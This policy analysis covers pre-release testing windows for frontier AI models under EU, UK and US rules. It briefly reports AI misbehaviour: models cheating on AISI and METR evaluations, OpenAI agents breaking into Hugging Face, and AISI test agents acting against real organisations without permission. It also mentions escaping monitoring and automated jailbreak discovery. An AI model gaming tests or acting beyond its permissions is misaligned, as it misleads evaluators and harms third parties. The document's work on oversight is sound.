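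METR has tried that kind of outside access without tying it to a launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information on how they used and monitored AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal tests. Regular access to the company's models might help with that risk, whereas a longer wait before launch would not.

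Nobody appears to have published the obvious trial of how much extra time helps, which would give one team a week with a model and an equally good team a month. The clearest evidence that testers find more with longer access is still a single anonymous account, that of the GPT-4 tester who had two months.

Better evidence comes from experiments that let the model itself work for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes its tests with Irregular, a security company. Evaluators normally stop a model after it has used a set number of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. When AISI raised that limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, the models solved about 8% of its tasks for the first time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an even larger effect. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of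 cyber task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

These experiments varied computing effort, not calendar time, so they do not prove that testers would find more in a longer window. A tester with a fast, unrestricted connection could use 50 million tokens per attempt and still finish in days. But if testers share a capped connection, extra computing effort quickly adds calendar time. For example, testers might make ten attempts at each of the 78 cyber tasks that AISI analysed in the later study, with a cap of 2 million tokens a minute. If every attempt used its full allowance, testing would take about 16 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and about 13 and a half days with a limit of 50 million. AISI's average cost at the higher limit was around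 $10 an attempt, so the 780 attempts would cost about $7,800. In that case, a higher usage cap would help the testers more than a larger budget.

### Does automation make a few days enough?

Testers' own tools give some support to OpenAI's claim that automation has cut testing to days. When METR looked for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model screened 385 test runs and flagged 27. METR's staff read only those 27 and confirmed 14. AISI has released one tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough and another that helps staff follow what an agent did. It has also published an automated method for finding jailbreaks that works against the best-defended models.

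In some fields, more testing also adds little. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly on METR's software tasks beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, and on a test of health questions, every model AISI tried levelled off within the usual limit. A few days may well be enough for questions like these.

Cyber tests, by contrast, are taking longer. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones do, so a compute limit that was adequate for last year's model may hide much of what this year's can do. The compute an agent needs also rises roughly in line with the time a person would take to do the same task. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. Testers can run separate attempts at the same time, but they cannot split one long attempt among several machines, since each step depends on the one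 before. Brown's conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes that evaluators publish performance at many levels of compute instead of a single score. This would be more informative but would take more work. AISI is trying to predict the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones, and if it succeeds, this part of testing could become much shorter.

Automated tests also become too easy as models improve. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber test, one that would require models to exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information on such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Evaluators can build harder tests before a model arrives, but only if they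 foresee which abilities it will have.

Cheating also makes the scores harder to trust. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Software can flag suspicious runs, but the GPT-5.6 Sol result depended on how people chose to count them. Faster software also does little to shorten a study with volunteers, who still need the same hours to attempt their tasks, and it does not speed up a developer's answers to testers' questions.

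So OpenAI's claim holds for a first screening of a model that resembles its predecessors. It is much weaker for a far more capable model, and AISI warned that automated tests alone cannot support strong claims.

### How many models at once

A longer window also means that more models are under test at the same time:

models under test at once = notified releases per year × window in days ÷ 365

If a law covered forty releases a year (an assumed figure) and AISI tested each for 30 days, it would be testing about 3.3 models on an average day. If each got the 62-day assessment, the average would be 6.8.

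AISI evaluated over 30 models in the two years from November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That is about 15 a year. If each took 30 days, AISI would have been testing an average of only 1.2 models at a time. AISI says it tested more systems in 2025 than ever before, but forty a year would still be well over twice its average for the first two years. Some of the 30 were already public when AISI tested them, so it could choose when to test those.

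Most releases will not need a full assessment. If AISI gave 8 of the forty releases a full assessment and the other 32 a quick check, it would be testing about 3.1 models at once, slightly fewer than if every model got 30 days. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar division for depth of access, with basic access for minor updates and the deepest access for step changes in capability. However, a model that wrongly passes the quick check would never get the full assessment, and AISI does not yet know how often its light tests miss something that the heavier ones would catch.

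Some weeks would also be busier than the average suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI released five models in about the first three weeks of September 2026. With a 30-day testing window for each, all five would have been under test at the same time in late August. A team that could test only three at once would have had to leave two waiting, and the notice period for those two would have kept running unless the law paused it for the regulator's own delays.

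## The EU duty to notify when a model crosses a threshold

A developer that trains a very large AI model for the European market must notify the European Commission, sometimes months before anyone outside the company can use the model. The duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and binds developers wherever they are based. Article 52, which sets the deadline, has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, but the Commission could not fine these developers until a year later.

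The EU deadline runs from a point in the model's training, whereas the notice periods in the earlier examples are counted back from the launch. The Commission may therefore get plenty of warning before launch or almost none, depending on how long the company takes to turn a trained model into a product.

### Which models the duty covers

The duty concerns "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model.

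According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

No one can benchmark a model before it exists, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The total includes later rounds of training as well as the first long run. A model below the threshold may still qualify because of what it can do, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that it should not qualify. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

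### When the two weeks begin

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The second trigger makes early warning possible. A company that has reserved enough chips for eight times the threshold knows before training starts that the model will exceed it, so the company can't wait to notify until its training compute reaches 10²⁵ operations.

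The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accordingly expect developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins. They can work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

The rate has to be the one that the chips sustain in practice, which is usually well below the manufacturer's maximum. Developers can also work from the design of the model:

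training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token: about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would need about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Both methods use figures that a company needs anyway to set its budget, although it has to add an estimate for the later rounds of training.

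The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. In most cases this will presumably be the compute estimate and the figures behind it. Article 52 does not require the developer to give a release date, describe its safeguards or offer access to the model.

The developer may argue in the notice that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must base this argument on the model's capabilities. A company that notifies before training has no test results for the model, so it can only offer forecasts or results from similar models. If the arguments don't convince the Commission, it must reject them, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk.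 Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision.

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that the developer has not reported, it may designate it as one. It may also designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

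The Commission clearly has the stronger argument that the Act covers unreleased models. A developer might object that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. But the duty to notify under Article 52 arises as soon as the company knows that a model will meet the condition, which would make little sense if nothing counted as a model until launch. A court could still have to settle the question.

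### A model that crosses the line in three days

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they pass 10²⁵ operations after 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. A full run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

Suppose also that the company needs another 60 days for further training, safeguards and its own tests, and then releases the model on day 83. The table shows the latest date for the notice, depending on when the two weeks start. The last row is about a smaller model that the company expected to stay below the threshold until it decided on extra training.

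| When the two weeks start | Latest notice | Warning before release on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| The company approves the run, 30 days before training | 16 days before training | 99 days |
| Training starts | Day 14 | 69 days |
| The count passes 10²⁵ | Day 17 | 66 days |
| Unplanned extra training takes a smaller model past 10²⁵ on day 78 | Day 92 | None; notice comes 9 days after release |

For a large, planned run, the EU duty gives far more warning than the 30 days in the earlier examples. A full assessment needs 72 days, including a ten-day wait for access, so 99 days' notice would be enough, but 69 would be three days too few. The Commission would learn only that the model was coming, however. For most of the notice period there would be no release candidate to test, and the company could finish sooner than expected. Testers could still use the early weeks to recruit volunteers, obtain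 ethical approval and write harder tests.

The last row shows how the duty can fail to give much warning before a release. The developer must notify "without delay", so waiting the full fortnight might be unlawful if it could easily have sent the notice sooner. But even a company that notifies immediately could give only a few days' warning if its model crosses the threshold on a Thursday and is released the following Tuesday.

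Article 52 does not stop the company in any of these cases from releasing the model once it has sent the notice, even if the Commission has not yet read it. Merger law, by contrast, bans many companies from completing a deal until the authority has had time to examine it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Articles 51 and 52 set few deadlines for a developer after it gives notice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) adds several more. Developers can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

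A company that signs must have a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses severe risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It must give the full text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approval. The office could therefore receive the framework as little as a week before launch.

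That week might be quite useful for a company's first large model. A company that already has a framework may have little new to send, because the framework covers its general approach and not just one model. But the company must also estimate in its framework when it expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built. This estimate, which may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, is the closest thing in the EU system to a forecast of dangerous capabilities. It concerns when the company will have the model, which may be well before the launch.

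The company must also write a Model Report that describes the model and its safeguards, gives the results of the risk assessment, and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

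This information would be very useful to the AI Office before a launch, but the company only has to send the report by the time the model goes on the market. It may send the report up to 15 business days later if the office considers that the company is acting in good faith. In that case, the company must promptly provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risks, but it can leave the detailed test results for the full report.

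In the example, a company that gave notice on day 14 would have to approve its framework by day 42, and the AI Office would have it by day 49. The Model Report would be due at the launch on day 83 but could arrive as late as day 104 without the company missing a deadline. In that case, the office would receive the test results three weeks after the public got the model.

The code also requires each Model Report to outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from its current ones. A regulator should get some idea of what is coming from these reports, though the code allows companies to change their plans.

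The code gives 20 business days as the time evaluators need for most evaluations. The filing deadlines do not guarantee that much time between the release candidate and the launch, so evaluators may have to test an earlier version. After release, signatories must generally give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

The deadlines before launch also depend on what counts as putting a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats this as the moment when the model first becomes available in the EU, whether by download, over the internet or inside another product. Under that definition, Google could hardly have treated the public launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro as less than a release by calling the model "experimental". Some internal use also counts, such as using the model for processes essential to a service the company sells. It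 is less clear whether using a model only for the company's own AI research would count.

### What the Commission can do with a warning

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to follow up a notice by demanding information, evaluating the model, ordering changes and imposing fines. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

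Officials would usually start by asking the developer questions. They can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if the scientific panel has raised an alert about systemic risk, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says evaluations are for checking that the developer is complying with the Act and for investigating systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry them out. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines, according to the law firm activeMind.legal.

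*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes what access can involve. The European Commission can ask for the model's parameters and source code, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can require the company to switch off logs that would show what the testers are doing. It can also set minimum speeds for the connection, which would deal with the usage caps that have slowed testers elsewhere.

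The regulation sets no deadline for granting access, so the Commission sets one in each decision. If it received a notice on day 14 of the example, and allowed two weeks for answers to its questions and another two for access, its testers could start on day 42. They would have 41 days before the launch, which is how long the full assessment takes when testers find nothing to fix. However, they would be testing an unfinished model, and the timetable assumes that officials make each decision on the day the previous deadline expires.

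The Commission can also keep a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This is a much narrower power than a standstill. If a developer has notified on time and met its other duties, the Commission has no infringement on which to base an order, even if it wants more time for testing. A developer that has failed to notify is in a weaker position, because that failure is itself an infringement.

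Fines take longer. The Commission first investigates, then gives the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. A fine for late notice may well make the developer notify more promptly next time, but the Commission is unlikely to impose it before the model in question launches.

Staff numbers will probably limit these powers more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about a third the size of AISI's technical staff.

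### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for reports from whistleblowers, who might be the first to reveal a model that a company has failed to report.

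Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers have notified on time. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish the dates of the notices, and it must protect trade secrets. A developer could send its notice a month late and appear on the list like any other. Even a list that looks complete may omit unreported models, because officials may not know a model exists until it goes on sale.

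An incident in July showed the limits of a notice during training. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Even a timely notice under Article 52 would not have told officials about the break-in, because it covers a model's existence, not what the model later does. A separate rule in the code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. At the time of the break-in, the Commission did not yet have the power to fine a developer for failing to notify it.

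### Is compute a good trigger?

The main argument for a compute trigger is that a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before the model exists, but can learn what it can do only by training and testing it. This is a strong argument where the aim is early warning. Companies also find a number easier to apply than a phrase like "high-impact capabilities", and officials can check it against records of chips and training time without running the model.

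Compute measures the effort that goes into a model, but regulators care about the result. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of it may be fairly harmless and some trained with little could be dangerous. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute. If they needed only a third as much compute each year as the year before, a capability that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations today would take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 8.9 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the EU threshold. Within two years, a fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

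According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Companies usually keep these figures secret, and outsiders had generally guessed too high. A regulator that relied on outside estimates could therefore have put several models on the wrong side of a threshold.

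Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June it has proposed 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His argument is more credible because the rule he wants would cover more of his own company's models. The run in the example above would also fall below a threshold of 10²⁶, because it ends at 8 × 10²⁵.

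Compute remains relevant despite the disclosure. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, one commenter pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. The EU threshold of 10²⁵ is also ten times lower than the figure Anthropic gave, so it probably still covers most frontier models. However, Anthropic has not published exact totals, and some of its models may be much closer to the threshold than others.

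A better measure of capability would help only if it were available early enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one candidate, pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after its first long stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers use it to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and assist users.

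The later stage of training can make a large difference to a model's capabilities. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Radar Digital notes that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the test conditions varied, so the comparison between the companies is rough. A regulator would face the same difficulty if it set one loss threshold for every developer.

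The EU's cumulative count includes compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer can't lower the count by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning. It does not include the compute a model uses to answer questions, although that compute made a large difference in AISI's cyber tests.

Anthropic would rather combine measures of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems the model does itself. It also wants independent evaluators to have access to the company's internal processes. These measures are closer to what regulators worry about, but most of them can be taken only once the model is trained. The capability route in Article 51 has the same weakness. An efficient developer that reaches the frontier with 9 × 10²⁴ operations must notify the Commission, but it may not know this until its own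 tests are nearly over.

A low compute threshold, by contrast, catches too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Even the lower figure is more than three times the number that AISI evaluated in its first two years. Many of these models will be well behind the frontier by then, and a regulator that tried to test them all would waste much of its time.

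David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later weakens the comparison, because it showed that some frontier models used less than a tenth of his figure.

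The answer to his point about costs depends on what a developer must do once its model crosses the threshold. In the EU, the developer takes on continuing duties on risk assessment, security and incident reporting, which could be a real burden for a small company. A UK law could instead set a low threshold that triggers only a short confidential notice, and require testing only for the models that seem most capable. An unnecessary notice would take the developer a few hours, whereas if the threshold were too high, AISI might first hear of a dangerous model at its launch.

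## The American 30-day window and who tests first

American developers have no federal duty to give their government advance notice of a frontier model. They briefly had one under a 2023 executive order from President Biden, which required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order that invites developers to let the government use their most capable models for up to 30 days before other outsiders get them.

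Most frontier developers are American, so this arrangement partly determines how much testing time AISI gets, as the September 2026 dispute over its access showed.

### What the order provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a voluntary framework with developers. It also told the departments to develop classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

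Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. They can help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. They can also give the government access to the model for "up to 30 days before they plan to release such models to other ...".

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company can give officials a model on Monday and its partners the same model on Tuesday and stay within the framework. It may also give officials no access at all, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Press reports often shorten the window to "30 days before release", which changes the meaning.

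The 30 days also end when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. If a company gives the government access on 1 March, its partners on 31 March and the public on 1 May, the window ends on 31 March, but the government has 61 days' warning of the public launch. The order sets no other end date if the company skips the partner stage, though officials would presumably use the date of the public launch.

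A developer could not enforce the 30-day limit in court, because the order creates no rights against the government. If officials wanted 45 days and had some other means of pressure, the company could still cite the limit when objecting.

The trigger also gives less warning than the EU's compute threshold. Because the tests are secret, companies may not know beforehand whether a model is covered, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out. To find out, they would have to approach the government while the model is unfinished. One advantage of secrecy is that developers can't train a model to do well or badly on tests they haven't seen.

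The order's threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking.

Biological and chemical risks do fall within separate agreements, also voluntary, between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI signed the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the two older agreements had been updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

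The order does not name CAISI, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected it to play a meaningful part in the reviews because much of the government's technical expertise is there. Its standing within the government is less clear, since Gizmodo described a White House directive from the same month as defanging the unit.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. That draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, had the same access clause but with 90 days instead of 30. It too was voluntary and ruled out licensing. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the only other notable difference is that the signed version includes the Commerce Secretary in the consultations.

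Accounts of the 90 days differed even then. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, under a draft shown to companies that week, they would be asked to provide models "at least 90 days" before release, but the leaked text has "up to 90 days". The wording may have changed between drafts, or somebody may have misread it. The difference matters a great deal to a company planning its launches, because it determines whether 90 days is the minimum or the maximum.

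The case for a long window was about cyber defence. Advanced models can make cyberattacks much more powerful, and early access would let the government protect its systems before attackers had the same tools, The Portland Medium reported. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon, wanted more government oversight of frontier models and had urged him to sign the order. OpenAI reportedly supported it too.

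David Sacks, who also objected to a low compute threshold, led the opposition to the draft. Politico reported, according to Gizmodo, that he told Trump the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly opposed the draft. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

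Some of the companies wanted 14 days. The reports give little detail about their reasons, but a company with a finished model loses sales each day it waits and may lose its lead. Trump settled on 30 days and signed less than two weeks after rejecting the draft. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this a minor win for the industry and thought the signed document was practically the same as the draft.

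Nobody in this argument seems to have based their figure on how long the tests take. By the earlier estimates, 14 days with immediate access would be enough for a quick check that found nothing wrong (11 days), but not for one followed by repairs and a retest (20 days). Thirty days would just cover the quick check, repairs and retest after a ten-day wait for access. A full assessment with a volunteer study needs 72 days including that wait, so of the three figures only 90 days would have been enough. The American window is slightly less tight than this suggests because a developer can continue repairs while the partners have the model, although the partners would then be using a version with known faults.

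### The unpublished framework

The White House had until 1 August to complete the framework. On 3 August an official said the White House had met the deadline, but did not say what the framework contained or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the document discussed at that meeting a current draft and was unsure whether it was final.

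The government decided to show the text only to companies that take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published. Several senators also wrote to ask for details. The text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

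One leaked feature of the framework is an exemption for open models. Officials told companies that they planned to review only closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption leaves out the releases for which prior testing matters most, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. Open-weight developers were also largely absent from the preview of the framework. The exemption may change little for the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models, because those companies would be unlikely to submit their models to the NSA voluntarily.

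The framework was also expected to set terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. These terms matter to developers because they would be giving an intelligence agency access to their most valuable product. Ropes & Gray advised companies to examine the terms carefully before agreeing, and noted that the choice of trusted partners could give some businesses an advantage over competitors.

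For Britain, the most important question was who counts as a trusted partner. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, and the British government did not respond to several requests for comment from Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). If AISI is a trusted partner, the American window ends when AISI gets the model; otherwise, the American timetable does not include AISI.

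### Voluntary review in practice

The government restricted two new models before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security and fearing that hostile users might get round the models' safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the controls banned use by foreign nationals even inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, so the company suspended access for everyone. In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, and soon afterwards it lifted the remaining restrictions.

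OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. A source quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said the company and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline. At the government's request, it replaced the launch with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were.

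Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing The Information. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that OpenAI executives pointed out at a briefing that the voluntary framework did not yet exist. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and the general launch followed on 9 July.

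OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later than it had intended, a fairly short delay. The delay would fit easily within the order's 30 days if they ran until the public launch, but they end at partner release, and the order doesn't let the government hold back a public launch after that. OpenAI delayed because of a request outside the order's terms, which it received just after seeing what happened to a rival.

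The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of Trump, and much of its article concerns how he might favour friends or punish enemies. But its central point rests on OpenAI's own account of why the company changed the launch. The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a power to restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review.

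The White House says participation is voluntary, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the lists of partners who get their most capable models early. In July, Google also showed the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, with no reported dispute. A company may well cooperate because it finds the review useful. The evidence of pressure is strong for Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 but weak for other models.

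Sacks had warned that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and for a few weeks it more or less did. But the compulsion came from export controls, which the government could have used even if Trump had never signed the order. The result was something like a standstill with no deadline and no published test for clearance. Under a statutory standstill, a company would at least know how long it might have to wait and how to challenge a refusal.

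Britain could not easily copy this voluntary approach. The American government can get companies to comply with a voluntary request because it controls exports and is a very large customer, while AISI has neither kind of influence over a company in California.

### How AISI lost its access and got it back

Anthropic's decision not to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI became public on 9 September. At the time, it looked like one company's choice about one model.

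Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York on 22 September, the day Anthropic and OpenAI launched their next models. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to the company's model.

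A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". AISI had nonetheless tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their public release. Either American reviewers had finished early enough to leave AISI time to test, or nobody had applied the policy strictly until September.

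The official's reason has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous until somebody fixes those flaws, and every extra organisation that holds it adds a risk of leaks or accidents. AISI's own test agents had acted against real organisations without permission that year. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so they would also benefit from an early warning. Keeping the September models from AISI also protected nobody once the companies had launched them to the public.

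On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. The British government announced the next day that AISI would keep its access.

The public learned of both the request and its withdrawal from newspapers, and the US government has published no rule on when AISI may have a model. Because the framework is still secret, a British minister could not tell Parliament whether the same thing might happen at the next launch.

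### When one review follows the other

If AISI has to wait for an American review to finish, and the company keeps its launch date, the American review comes straight out of AISI's time. The earlier formula for useful testing time needs one more term:

British testing time = N − U − A − R

U is the number of days the US government has the model to itself. A, the wait for access, now begins when the American review ends. N and R are still the notice period and the time for repairs. If the result is negative, AISI has no useful testing time.

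The table assumes that the release candidate is ready 30 days before launch and that repairs take 7 days. In the middle column, AISI starts arranging access only when the American review is over, and the arrangements take 10 days. In the last column, AISI has arranged access beforehand and can start testing immediately.

| Days of US review first | British testing days, access takes 10 more days | British testing days, access already arranged |
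|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 23 |
| 7 | 6 | 16 |
| 14 | 0 | 9 |
| 21 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

A two-week American review would leave AISI too little time for useful testing if AISI had made no preparations. If it had signed the agreements and set up a secure connection during the review, it would still have nine days, enough for the light tests and part of the analysis. A notification duty would therefore have some value even when AISI can't yet have the model, because AISI could make these preparations while it waits.

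If the American review took the full 30 days, Britain would need 60 days' notice to keep the 13 days in the first row, or 50 days if AISI arranged access in advance. Few companies are likely to have a finished version that early. AISI would probably have to test an older version, or the company would have to postpone its launch.

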